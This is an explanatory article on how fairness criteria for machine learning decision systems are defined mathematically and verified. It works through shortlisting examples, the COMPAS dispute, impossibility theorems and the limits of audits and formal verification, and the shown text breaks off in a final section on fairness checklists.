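# Can fairness, accountability and transparency be defined and verified mathematically in machine learning systems?

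## What it means to state and verify such a property

Banks, employers, courts and welfare offices use machine learning systems to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, bail or a benefit. A machine learning system is a program whose rule for turning inputs into outputs is derived from past data rather than written by hand. People want these systems to be fair, transparent and accountable. Fairness concerns whether outcomes put people at a disadvantage because of characteristics such as race or sex. Transparency concerns whether someone outside can see how the system arrived at an outcome. Accountability concerns who answers for the outcome, and scholars often define it as a relation between an actor who must explain some conduct and a forum that may judge it. For more than a decade, computer scientists have tried to express these demands as mathematical statements, so that they could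 calculate, and perhaps prove, whether a given system meets them.

The three words came together in the title of a workshop, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, which Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas organised on 12 December 2014 at the conference now called NeurIPS. Their call drew on a White House report on big data from that year, which had raised the possibility that automated decisions could discriminate without anyone intending it, and that an "opaque decision-making environment" threatened people's autonomy. The organisers asked, among other questions, "What are meaningful formal fairness properties?" and whether there were practical ways to test existing classifiers for compliance with a policy, so both definition and verification were on the agenda from the start. The workshops ran for over four years and grew into a conference, FAT*, which first met at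 New York University's law school in February 2018. It affiliated with the Association for Computing Machinery in 2019 and has met as ACM FAccT since the 2020 conference. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), a review of the conference's output, put more work on governance and accountability at the top of its list of needs.

### A decision system in five letters

Most formulas in this literature use five quantities. The notation below comes from *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018), a catalogue of fairness definitions. The example is a model that shortlists job applicants.

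| Letter | Meaning | In the shortlisting model |
|---|---|---|
| X | features known when the decision falls | experience, qualifications, test results |
| A | protected attribute | sex |
| Y | true outcome, not yet known | 1 if the applicant would do the job well, 0 if not |
| S | score | the model's estimate of the probability that Y is 1 |
| D | decision | 1 for shortlisted, 0 for rejected |

Usually D is 1 when S reaches some threshold. P(D = 1 | A = a) is the probability of a place on the shortlist, given membership of group a. Other authors use different letters. For example, Barocas, Hardt and Arvind Narayanan write R for the score and Ŷ for the decision in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning.

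The base rate of a group is P(Y = 1 | A = a), the share of its members for whom the predicted outcome is in fact true. If 600 men and 400 women apply, and 300 of the men and 160 of the women would do the job well, the base rates are 50% and 40%. Unequal base rates cause much of the trouble in this field, including the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score for defendants in American courts. Base rates also depend on how the firm records Y. Nobody can record whether each applicant would do the job well, so a firm will use a manager's rating or how long people stayed. A group that managers rate harshly will then have a low base rate in the data, whatever its members can do. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same difficulty in criminal justice, where re-arrest is used as a proxy for crime.

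The population distribution is the probability of each combination of X, A and Y among the people who reach the system. For instance, it gives how often an applicant is a woman with six years' experience and a degree. Almost every fairness formula refers to it. The textbook rightly calls the step from a human population to a probability distribution "a significant shift in perspective", because people move, learn and react, while a distribution stays the same however many samples are drawn from it. Using a fixed distribution also assumes that the decision has no effect on Y, which is false when, for instance, a school predicts that a student will drop out and then steps in to help.

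The distribution also doesn't show how people came to be in it. A firm that advertises a post mainly to men will have an unrepresentative pool of applicants, even if a model then treats everyone in that pool fairly. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a system may satisfy a fairness criterion on the people it is applied to even though the process that brought them there was unfair.

### Three questions about the shortlist

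Suppose the firm announces that its model treats men and women equally. We can ask whether the claim is exact, whether anyone can work out if it is true, and whether someone outside the firm can confirm it for the model now in use. These questions have separate answers, but people can easily mistake a yes to one for a yes to all three.

As it stands the claim is not exact. Here is a version that is: among people who apply for this post, the shortlisting rates of men and women differ by no more than five percentage points. In symbols,

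|P(D = 1 | A = a) − P(D = 1 | A = b)| ≤ 0.05.

This is demographic parity, meaning equal rates of favourable decisions, within a tolerance. To write it, the firm had to choose the groups, the decision, the population and the tolerance. A critic can dispute each choice, but the meaning of the sentence is clear. *Classification* points out that the joint distribution of the variables is enough to decide unambiguously whether a criterion of this kind holds. For equal acceptance rates between two groups, three probabilities are enough: the probability of being in group a, the probability of being accepted and in group a, and the probability of being accepted and in the other group.

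An exact definition of a property does not necessarily provide a way to check it. *Towards Logical Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2019) writes accuracy, robustness and several kinds of fairness as formulas in a logic that can express statements such as "this holds with probability above 0.95". Kawamoto says the work offers no method for checking or guaranteeing these properties and leaves that to future research.

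The firm can compute the answer only if it knows the applicant pool as well as the model. Suppose the model shortlists everyone with five years of unbroken employment and nobody else. If 30% of the men who apply and 20% of the women qualify, the gap is ten percentage points and the specification fails. If the firm then advertises on a different site and 25% of each sex in the new pool qualifies, the same model has a gap of zero and meets the specification.

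A real firm does not have those percentages for applicants it has yet to see. It has a sample. Say it draws 600 past applications at random from a stable pool, 400 from men and 200 from women, and finds that the model shortlisted 100 of the men (25%) and 42 of the women (21%). The observed gap of four points is inside the tolerance. But with samples of this size the usual 95% margin of error is about seven points either way, so the data are compatible with a true gap anywhere from three points in women's favour to eleven in men's. To bring the margin down to one point, the firm would need roughly 13,600 applicants of each sex. (Had the claim been only about those 600 people, no estimate would be necessary. The firm could count.)

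Criteria that mention Y are even harder to verify, because the firm learns how well people do the job only if it hires them. Mitchell and colleagues call this problem selective labels. A lender learns whether people repay only if it gives them a loan, and a court cannot observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. An analyst can apply the pattern found among the people selected to those who were not, but this is risky where the two groups look different. The analyst can instead assume that past decision-makers rejected the right people, but this assumes much of what a fairness check is supposed to test.

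People outside the firm have a harder time verifying its claim. A rejected applicant sees one decision, which reveals almost nothing about a rate. A researcher with black-box access, meaning the ability to submit inputs and see outputs, can learn a good deal about the model by submitting thousands of invented applications, but these are not a sample of the people who apply. A regulator can demand the firm's records but must then check that they are complete and came from the model now in use. The firm might know that its claim is true and still be unable to convince anyone who does not already trust it.

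### Proof, estimate and attestation

A firm can back its claim with several kinds of evidence. The *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, from the British government's science department (DSIT), lists formal verification, performance testing, bias audit and certification. These support quite different conclusions, though a hurried buyer could take them for stronger and weaker forms of the same evidence.

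A proof establishes that a statement follows from premises. For the model that looks only at unbroken employment, one line proves that changing only an applicant's sex never changes the decision, because the rule never uses A. The proof covers every possible applicant and needs no data. The model can still produce the ten-point gap in the first pool, because the absence of such a gap is a different property. Neural networks do not allow one-line proofs, and researchers have built software that analyzes whole regions of inputs at once. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from an American meeting of specialists in verification and machine learning, counts such worst-case guarantees as strong assurance. One of its examples is a family of networks meant to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft in mid-air. The report adds that the methods scale badly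 and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, for which no one has a formula.

An estimate infers something about a population from a sample, and it should come with a margin of error and a level of confidence. The 95% in the shortlisting example means that if the sampling were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true gap. The workshop participants judged probabilistic guarantees more feasible for complex systems than worst-case ones. However, they noted that probabilistic guarantees can miss rare events and rest on assumptions about the distribution of inputs, which may not hold in practice. For example, if a firm sampled last year's applicants and has since changed where it advertises, the margin of error does not account for any resulting change in the applicant pool, because it covers only chance variation between samples.

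An attestation is a document in which somebody declares that a system complies. How strong it is as evidence depends on who examined the system and what they examined. DSIT uses "certification" only when an independent body attests that a product has met objective standards, but many attestations involve no such body. For example, Annex III of the European Union's AI Act classes systems that "analyse and filter job applications" as high-risk. Under Article 43, in its original wording, the provider of such a system assesses conformity by "internal control", without a notified body, the Act's term for an authorised outside assessor. Under Annex VI, the provider verifies its own quality management system and examines its own technical documentation against the Act's requirements.

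Tristan Marcelin's *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Union amended the Act in 2026 and that these high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still writing the rest. A provider's declaration alone does not show whether it is based on a careful estimate, a proof, or neither.

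### Why learned models are harder to verify than ordinary programs

In *Trustworthy AI*, Jeannette Wing (2021) called on specialists in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for proving programs correct, to work on machine learning. Engineers have long wanted computing systems to be reliable, safe, secure and private. Wing adds further properties for AI, including fairness, accountability, transparency and robustness (how sensitive an output is to changes in the input), and argues that formal methods can help with these too. A formal proof covers every input, even when there are infinitely many and testing them one at a time could never finish. A failed proof attempt can also yield a counterexample, a particular input on which the system goes wrong, which helps engineers find the fault. Intel, Microsoft and Amazon already use formal methods on hardware and software.

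In the traditional setting the task is to show

M ⊨ P,

which reads "M satisfies P", where M is a program and P a property such as "never returns a negative number". If the program interacts with other things, the verifier also writes down assumptions about its environment E, and shows E, M ⊨ P. Wing then puts a learned model in the place of M and a property such as fairness in the place of P, and finds that two things change.

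Verifying a machine learning model involves probability. The inputs come from an uncertain world, the outputs carry probabilities, and the properties concern rates and expected values, so yes-or-no logic is not enough. Wing loosely describes the labels on a neural network's connections as probabilities, but they are numerical weights, and many trained networks return the same output every time for the same input. For the shortlisting model, most of the uncertainty is in who applies and how they would turn out. The model's size and legibility also matter, since no programmer wrote it and its internal structure was never meant for a human reader.

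The other change is the role of data, which Wing thinks may be the more significant. The task becomes

Data, M ⊨ P.

The data include the examples used for training and testing, and also the unseen cases that the model will meet in use, which someone has to describe in advance. An ordinary correctness property holds for all inputs, but requiring demographic parity to hold for all populations asks too much. If a model shortlists one kind of applicant and rejects another, then in a population where all the men are of the first kind and all the women are of the second, it shortlists 100% of the men and 0% of the women. Only a model that gives everyone the same chance, whatever their qualifications, passes on every conceivable population, and no employer wants such a model. Wing therefore rules out proving properties for all distributions, and asks how to specify the class of distributions over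 which a property should hold. A recruiting tool trained on one pool of applicants should ideally be fair on any future pool that is "similar", and someone has to define that word formally.

Wing recognizes a circularity here. A proof that relies on a description of future applicants is only as reliable as that description, which may well repeat the assumptions used to build the model. Wing suggests checking the description separately with statistical tools, or starting with one small enough to inspect by hand and refining it. The statistical check again relies on a sample and has a margin of error, so a fairness proof for a model in use will often depend on an estimate.

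Wing also concedes that some properties, including transparency, have not yet been formalised or may not be formalisable, and that verification "will be limited to what can be formalized". In practice, verification has covered less than that. According to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), research on verifying learned models has concentrated largely on local robustness, the property that small changes to an input do not change the output. The standard language for posing problems to verification tools was designed with that property in mind. It cannot express hyperproperties, which compare several runs of a system, such as the claim that two applicants who differ only in sex get the same decision.

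A flawless proof does not show that P was the right property to prove. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which is about machines such as vehicles and robots, calls this problem the specification bottleneck, where a formula is well formed but misrepresents the requirement it came from or leaves out an important exception. Automatic proof checkers do not help with this. *AutoAssumption* (2026), which uses the proof checker Lean on algorithms for running machine learning models, points out that Lean checks a proof against the statement of the problem but does not check whether that statement describes the field correctly. A person has to read the statement and judge whether it means what people in the field mean. For the shortlist, that person would have to decide whether a five-point gap in shortlisting rates fits what people meant by treating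 men and women equally.

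## Fairness as a comparison between groups

People who say that a shortlist treated their group unfairly may mean that few of its members were on it, that qualified members were left out, or that the same score counted for less when a member of the group had it. Each complaint compares a different rate between groups, and one model can have equal rates on some comparisons and very unequal rates on others.

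Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of groups a and b. In group a, 500 applicants are qualified, meaning they would do the job well (Y = 1), and in group b, 200 are qualified. The model shortlists 400 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants from group a, and 160 qualified and 40 unqualified applicants from group b.

| Rate | How to compute it | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | shortlisted ÷ all applicants | 500/1,000 = 0.50 | 200/1,000 = 0.20 |
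| True positive rate | qualified and shortlisted ÷ all qualified | 400/500 = 0.80 | 160/200 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate | unqualified and shortlisted ÷ all unqualified | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |
| Precision | qualified and shortlisted ÷ all shortlisted | 400/500 = 0.80 | 160/200 = 0.80 |

### Equal selection rates

Without the tolerance in the firm's earlier claim, demographic parity requires equal shortlisting rates:

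P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b).

This addresses the complaint that a group gets fewer places than expected for its size, whatever the reason. The model in the table fails, with rates of 50% for one group and 20% for the other.

In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) gave an early formal statement of demographic parity that includes a tolerance. A system satisfies statistical parity "up to bias ε" if the probability of any outcome, or set of outcomes, differs between the two groups by at most ε. The five-point tolerance for the shortlist is ε = 0.05. They credit the criterion with neutralising redundant encodings, other features that reveal the protected attribute. For example, a firm can delete sex from its data and still have a model that in effect infers it from career breaks and hobbies. A check for demographic parity would detect any resulting gap in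 selection rates, because the criterion depends only on who gets shortlisted.

However, the same paper argues that parity is not enough. A firm that wants to discriminate later can deliberately pick unqualified members of a group now, at the required rate, and then point to their poor results. In a milder version that the paper cites, firms make sure to interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the best ones. Ignorance can have the same effect. If the most talented people in one culture study engineering and the most talented in another study finance, a firm that looks for economics graduates in both will choose badly from the first, even if it selects from both at equal rates.

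Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, added that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. In the table's example, a perfect model would shortlist the 500 qualified applicants in group a and the 200 in group b, giving selection rates of 0.50 and 0.20, the same as the flawed model's. To shortlist 500 from each group, the firm would have to take at least 300 unqualified people from group b.

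How serious this is depends on whether the record of Y is reliable. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends demographic parity where that record is flawed or biased, and calls it misleading where the groups' base rates differ. But a group would have a low recorded base rate in either case, so the rate alone can't show which case applies.

### Equal error rates

Hardt and colleagues proposed comparing people who have the same true outcome. Equal opportunity is the equation

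P(D = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) = P(D = 1 | A = b, Y = 1).

One definition of fairness requires qualified applicants to have the same chance of being shortlisted in both groups. It addresses the complaint that the firm passes over qualified applicants from one group more often than from the other. The model meets this definition because it shortlists 80% of the qualified applicants in each group.

Equalized odds extends the requirement to the unqualified:

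P(D = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(D = 1 | A = b, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

This also addresses the complaint that one group gets more of the benefit, or the harm, of the model's mistakes. The model fails here because an unqualified applicant has a 20% chance of a place in group a but only a 5% chance in group b. An employer might not mind this, but false positives matter much more when a positive decision harms the person it is about. For example, the news organisation ProPublica objected that COMPAS too often gave high-risk scores to black defendants who did not reoffend.

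A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds, but a model that works well only for the majority does not. Hardt and colleagues therefore argue that the criterion gives firms a reason to collect better data about everyone else. However, equalized odds doesn't guarantee that a model is any good, because a model that rejects every applicant also satisfies it, along with equal opportunity and demographic parity.

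*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines a looser version for scores. Balance for the positive class means that people whose true outcome is positive have the same average score in each group. Balance for the negative class is the same condition for people whose true outcome is negative.

### Equal meaning of a decision or a score

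An employer reading the shortlist doesn't know who is qualified. The employer sees the decision and wants to know how far to rely on it. Predictive parity is the equation

P(Y = 1 | A = a, D = 1) = P(Y = 1 | A = b, D = 1).

Predictive parity requires that, among the people shortlisted, the same share of each group is qualified. It addresses the complaint that being shortlisted is weaker evidence of qualification for one group than for another. The model meets this criterion because 80% of the people it shortlists from each group are qualified.

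Calibration within groups applies the same idea to every value of the score:

P(Y = 1 | A = g, S = s) = s, for every group g and every score s.

Calibration requires a score to mean the same thing in every group, so that of the people in any group who score 0.7, 70% are qualified. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a score's meaning varied by group, whoever used the scores would have an incentive to treat two people with the same score differently because of their groups.

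Predictive parity is closely related to calibration, but a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity once someone sets a threshold, as Chouldechova (2017) notes in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Suppose the score is calibrated and everyone above the threshold scores either 0.9 or 0.6. Group a has 100 people at each score, so 150 of its 200 shortlisted applicants are qualified, a precision of 75%. Group b has 50 people at 0.9 and 150 at 0.6, so 135 of its 200 are qualified, or 67.5%. Precision differs even though both groups faced the same threshold and each score meant the same chance of being qualified in both. A difference in precision is therefore weak evidence that the firm set a different threshold for each group.

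A model can also be calibrated within groups and still discriminate crudely. In the two-group example, a model could give all of group a the score 0.5 and all of group b the score 0.2. These are the groups' base rates, so the model is perfectly calibrated within each group. With a threshold of 0.3, the firm would then shortlist everyone in group a and nobody in group b, without considering individual applications.

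### Three statements of independence

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reduce these criteria to three statements about S, A and Y. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", so S ⊥ A means that knowing a person's group gives no information about their score. "Given Y" means that the statement holds separately among people with Y = 1 and among people with Y = 0.

| Statement | Name | In words | Related criteria |
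|---|---|---|---|
| S ⊥ A | independence | scores have the same distribution in every group | demographic parity |
| S ⊥ A given Y | separation | among people with the same true outcome, scores have the same distribution in every group | equalized odds; equal opportunity covers only Y = 1 |
| Y ⊥ A given S | sufficiency | among people with the same score, the same share of every group is truly positive | calibration within groups; predictive parity covers only D = 1 |

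For a model that gives only a yes or a no, D takes the place of S. The table helps explain the mixed results. The model passes the half of separation that concerns qualified people and fails the half that concerns unqualified people. It also passes only half of sufficiency. Among the people it shortlists, 80% of each group are qualified, but among those it rejects, 20% of group a (100 of 500) and 5% of group b (40 of 800) are qualified. Because the base rates differ, no imperfect model of any practical use could pass all three criteria in full.

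Sufficiency is slightly weaker than calibration within groups. If half the people who score 0.3 in each group are qualified, sufficiency holds at that score, but calibration fails because the score doesn't match the proportion qualified. Relabelling the score as 0.5 fixes this. Chouldechova uses the word "calibration" for the weaker condition. Mitchell and colleagues complain of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation" in this field, and demographic parity alone is also called statistical parity, equal acceptance rate, benchmarking and group fairness. Readers of an audit therefore need the equation to be sure which condition a name refers to.

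If scores satisfy independence or separation, so do decisions made by applying any single threshold to everyone. Sufficiency doesn't necessarily carry over from scores to decisions, as the example with scores of 0.9 and 0.6 showed, so an auditor who has checked that a score is calibrated must also check the decisions.

None of the three criteria refers to how the model works, and Hardt and colleagues call such criteria oblivious. In the two-group example, eight counts are enough to check all three: how many people in each group are qualified and shortlisted, qualified and rejected, unqualified and shortlisted, and unqualified and rejected. An auditor with good records can therefore check the criteria without seeing the model. But a manager's spite or bad schools could produce the same eight counts, and no oblivious criterion can distinguish between these causes.

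### What the formulas leave open

Exact equality almost never occurs in real data, so anyone applying a criterion has to decide how to measure a departure from it. One option is the difference between two rates. Another is their ratio, as in the impact ratio of a group g:

impact ratio of g = P(D = 1 | A = g) ÷ the highest selection rate of any group.

The four-fifths rule, from American guidelines on employee selection (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In the two-group example, group b's impact ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.50 = 0.4, half the rule's minimum of 0.8.

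In December 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). New York City also uses the formula. Its Local Law 144 requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the audits must report selection rates and impact ratios, according to Barach's *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026).

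Differences and ratios can rank two systems in opposite order:

| | Selection rates | Difference | Ratio of selection rates | Ratio of rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 50% and 42% | 8 points | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| System 2 | 5% and 2% | 3 points | 0.40 | 0.97 |

System 2 is more equal when the auditor measures the difference between the groups' selection rates or the ratio of their rejection rates. It is much less equal when the auditor measures the ratio of selection rates, because members of one group are two and a half times as likely to be selected as members of the other. The difference is the same size whether the auditor counts selections or rejections.

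It seems reasonable to prefer the ratio of selection rates when places are scarce and valuable, and the difference when the number of people affected by the disparity matters most. *Fair Enough* (2023), a guide to evaluating fairness in language processing, likewise recommends ratios for measuring relative disparities. When the main concern is how well each group fares, it recommends keeping the groups' own scores, without subtracting or dividing them. With more than two groups, someone must also choose between the worst gap and an average, which can hide one group that does very badly.

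The tolerances in common use are conventions. *Fair Enough* (2021), which groups similar fairness metrics into clusters, counts differences beyond 0.1 in either direction as unfair, along with ratios below 0.8 or above 1.2. System 2 passes the first test and fails the second. The result of the ratio test can also depend on which rate is divided by which. A ratio of 0.81 passes, but dividing the same two rates the other way round gives about 1.23, which fails. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) also uses 0.1 for differences, and calls it a research convention with no legal standing. It adds that the harmful direction of a ratio depends on what the model predicts. A minority ratio below 0.8 is unfavourable to the minority if the model predicts passing the bar exam, but if it predicts defaulting on a loan, a ratio above 1 is unfavourable.

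The threshold applied to the score can also change whether a system is judged fair. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) proposes an index of how much a set of metrics conflict and recomputes it across a range of thresholds. Half of the index is based on the metrics' values and half on how they rank the groups. A high value is a reason for an auditor not to rely on a single metric, but it doesn't show which metric to trust.

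Someone also has to choose which groups to compare. The COMPAS data that Chouldechova analysed contain six racial groups, but the analysis compares only the two largest, which make up 85% of the people, so its results don't cover the other 15%. Dwork and colleagues warned that parity between two groups still allows disparities within them, since a firm can meet its quota for a group while avoiding some of that group's members.

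An auditor may also compare only people who are alike in some respect, such as applicants with a degree. This is sensible if the job needs a degree. If it doesn't, and fewer members of group b have one, the comparison hides discrimination against them.

The choice of Y, the outcome to be predicted, probably matters most. Barach tests a hiring audit on American census data, using an income above $50,000 as a stand-in for advancing to the next stage. There, 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women earn that much. A model that predicted this perfectly would satisfy equalized odds but have an impact ratio of 0.36. Whether to call it fair depends on whether income measures merit, which can't be settled with the equations because they take Y as given.

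Errors in Y can also make a failing model appear to pass. Suppose 300 people in group b are qualified, but the firm wrongly records 100 of them as unqualified, all among the applicants it rejected. The recorded true positive rate is still 160/200, or 80%, the same as group a's, but the real rate is 160/300, or 53%.

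## Why the group criteria cannot all hold together

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS, a risk score made by the company Northpointe and used in American courts, predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide on release before trial. In 2016 ProPublica obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 and checked which defendants had been arrested for a new crime within two years. Scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending. A positive decision here means a higher-risk label.

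| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (arrested again within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate (higher-risk label, among those not arrested again) | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (low-risk label, among those arrested again) | 28% | 48% |
| Precision (arrested again, among those with a higher-risk label) | 63% | 59% |

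ProPublica concluded that the COMPAS score was biased because Black defendants who were not arrested again were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been labelled higher risk. Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, because defendants labelled higher risk had roughly the same chance of rearrest in both groups. Anthony Flores and two co-authors argued that the proper test was calibration, and found that COMPAS passed it. Chouldechova reviewed the exchange and confirmed both sides' findings on the same data.

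Specialists in educational and employment testing had already met this problem in the 1960s and 1970s. Richard Darlington, Robert Thorndike and others proposed several definitions of a fair test and showed that they could not all hold at once, as *The Pokémon Theorem* recounts (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026).

The COMPAS figures have weaknesses. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its dataset, which raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affects precision but has little effect on the error rates. A more serious concern is that the figures use rearrest as a proxy for crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from the other, every percentage in the table could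 be misleading. But correcting either problem would remove the conflict between the criteria only if it happened to make the two base rates equal.

### One equation ties the rates together

Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. The model's positive decisions then include

- N × p × TPR true positives, and
- N × (1 − p) × FPR false positives.

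If PPV (positive predictive value) stands for precision, the ratio of false positives to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting this equal to the ratio of the two expressions above, and rearranging, gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

The equation linking a group's base rate, precision, true positive rate and false positive rate holds for every model and every group, because it depends only on counts of people. If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ.

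In the two-group example, the shortlisting model has a true positive rate and precision of 0.8 in each group. The identity gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 in group a, where half the applicants are qualified, and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 in group b, where a fifth are qualified.

Suppose the firm wants equalized odds and raises group b's false positive rate to 0.20. It must now shortlist 160 of the 800 unqualified applicants in group b instead of 40. It still shortlists 160 qualified ones, so precision falls from 0.8 to 160/320, or 0.5. The firm could instead keep precision at 0.8 and lower group a's false positive rate to 0.05. To do so, it could shortlist only 25 unqualified applicants from group a and only 100 of the 500 qualified ones, which would cut group a's true positive rate from 80% to 20%.

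There is an exception. Matsui Smola and Smola point out that the conflict disappears if the model makes no false positives at all. A firm that shortlists exactly half of the qualified applicants in each group, and nobody else, has equalized odds and predictive parity whatever the base rates, although it misses half the people it wants. (A model with no true positives also escapes, but nobody would use it.)

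The identity explains much of the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found in COMPAS, but not all of it. If black defendants had had the same true positive rate (52%) and precision (59%) as white defendants, their base rate of 51% would have given them a false positive rate of about 38%, against 23% for white defendants. Their actual rate was higher, at 45%, because COMPAS also labelled a larger share of black reoffenders as higher risk (72% against 52%), which the identity did not require. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

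The gap in false positive rates matters once the label has consequences. If a higher-risk label adds twelve months to a sentence, then by Chouldechova's formula the average difference in sentence among people who would not have reoffended is twelve months multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. Black defendants in this group would receive sentences about two and a half months longer on average (12 × (0.449 − 0.235)).

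Chouldechova sets out three ways to adjust such a score, each of which gives up one equality to keep the other two. The first holds precision equal and lowers the false positive rate for black defendants to the white level, but this would raise their false negative rate from 28% to around 70%, a large loss of accuracy. The second holds precision and false negative rates equal and leaves false positive rates unequal. The third lets precision differ, for example by using a different cut-off for each group. If black defendants had the same error rates as white defendants, the identity implies that their precision would be about 70%, compared with 59% for white defendants. Chouldechova thinks this may be the best choice in some cases, but a judge would have to remember that the label was more likely to be correct for a black defendant than for a white one.

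### The same conflict for scores

The identity concerns yes-or-no decisions at one threshold, but a conflict remains even if judges are given the score itself. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can satisfy calibration within groups, balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class together only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

The proof starts from calibration, which means that of the people in a group who score s, a fraction s are truly positive. Their scores therefore add up to the number of positives among them. The same holds for every value of s, so the scores of everyone in the group add up to its total number of positives. Dividing both by the size of the group shows that its average score equals its base rate, the fraction of its members who are positive.

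Now let m₁ be the average score of people whose true outcome is positive and m₀ that of people whose true outcome is negative. By the two balance conditions, these averages are the same in both groups. Each group's overall average is a mixture of them, weighted by its base rate:

p_a m₁ + (1 − p_a) m₀ = p_a

p_b m₁ + (1 − p_b) m₀ = p_b.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

(p_a − p_b)(m₁ − m₀) = p_a − p_b.

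If the base rates differ, we can divide by their difference and get m₁ − m₀ = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so m₁ must be 1 and m₀ must be 0, which means that every positive person scores 1 and every negative person scores 0. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and this conclusion doesn't follow. Giving everybody the common base rate as their score then meets all three conditions, though such a score is useless for telling people apart.

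With the numbers from the shortlist, suppose the average score in both groups is 0.7 for qualified applicants and 0.3 for unqualified ones. Group a has a base rate of 0.5, so its average score is 0.5, as calibration requires. Group b's average score is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38, but only 20% of its applicants are qualified. For at least some applicants in group b, the score must therefore overstate the chance of being qualified.

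The theorem applies however the scores are produced, whether by a neural network or by a panel of human experts estimating probabilities. Letting the model see people's group membership doesn't avoid the conflict. The proof also doesn't require full calibration. Rush Stewart and colleagues showed in 2024 that it is enough for the average score to miss the base rate by the same amount in both groups, as Matsui Smola and Smola report. The theorem therefore still applies to a score that overstates everyone's risk by five points.

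### Which pairs conflict

Matsui Smola and Smola collect the conflicts between independence, separation and sufficiency in a single theorem, which sharpens results from the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan. The theorem assumes that base rates differ between groups.

| Pair | What can satisfy both |
|---|---|
| Independence and separation | only a score that carries no information about the outcome |
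| Separation and sufficiency | only a score that determines the outcome without error |
| Independence and sufficiency | no score at all |

The first row follows from counting again. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. With the same TPR and FPR in both groups, the selection rates differ by

(p_a − p_b) × (TPR − FPR),

which is zero only if TPR equals FPR. Qualified people are then no more likely than unqualified people to get on the shortlist, and the firm might as well draw lots. For the last row, sufficiency means that each score corresponds to one probability of being truly positive, the same in both groups. The average of those probabilities in each group is its base rate. Independence gives both groups the same spread of scores and so the same average, which contradicts the assumption that the base rates differ.

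These are statements about the full criteria. The versions that compare a single rate are easier to combine, as the two-group example shows:

- The original model satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity.
- A model that shortlists 160 qualified and 40 unqualified people from each group satisfies demographic parity and predictive parity.
- A model that shortlists 400 qualified people from group a, and 160 qualified and 240 unqualified people from group b, satisfies demographic parity and equal opportunity.

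No useful model can satisfy all three of these weaker criteria while the base rates differ. The share of a group that is both qualified and shortlisted equals the base rate multiplied by the true positive rate, and also the selection rate multiplied by the precision. If the true positive rate, selection rate and precision match across groups, the base rates must match too, unless the model shortlists no qualified people. An auditor can use this to check a vendor's figures without seeing the model. If the vendor reports different base rates but equal selection rates, true positive rates and precision, at least one of the figures is wrong.

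### Can any checklist certify fairness?

All of these conflicts disappear when base rates are equal. But Matsui Smola and Smola prove that even then, no finite list of criteria can establish that a model is fair, at least in one sense of "fair".

A group criterion can be treated as a comparison of averages. It is satisfied if some quantity computed from a person's features has the same average in both groups. For demographic parity, the quantity is 1 if the model selects the person and 0 if it doesn't. Other criteria compare averages only among people with a given true outcome, or use a quantity computed from both features and outcomes.

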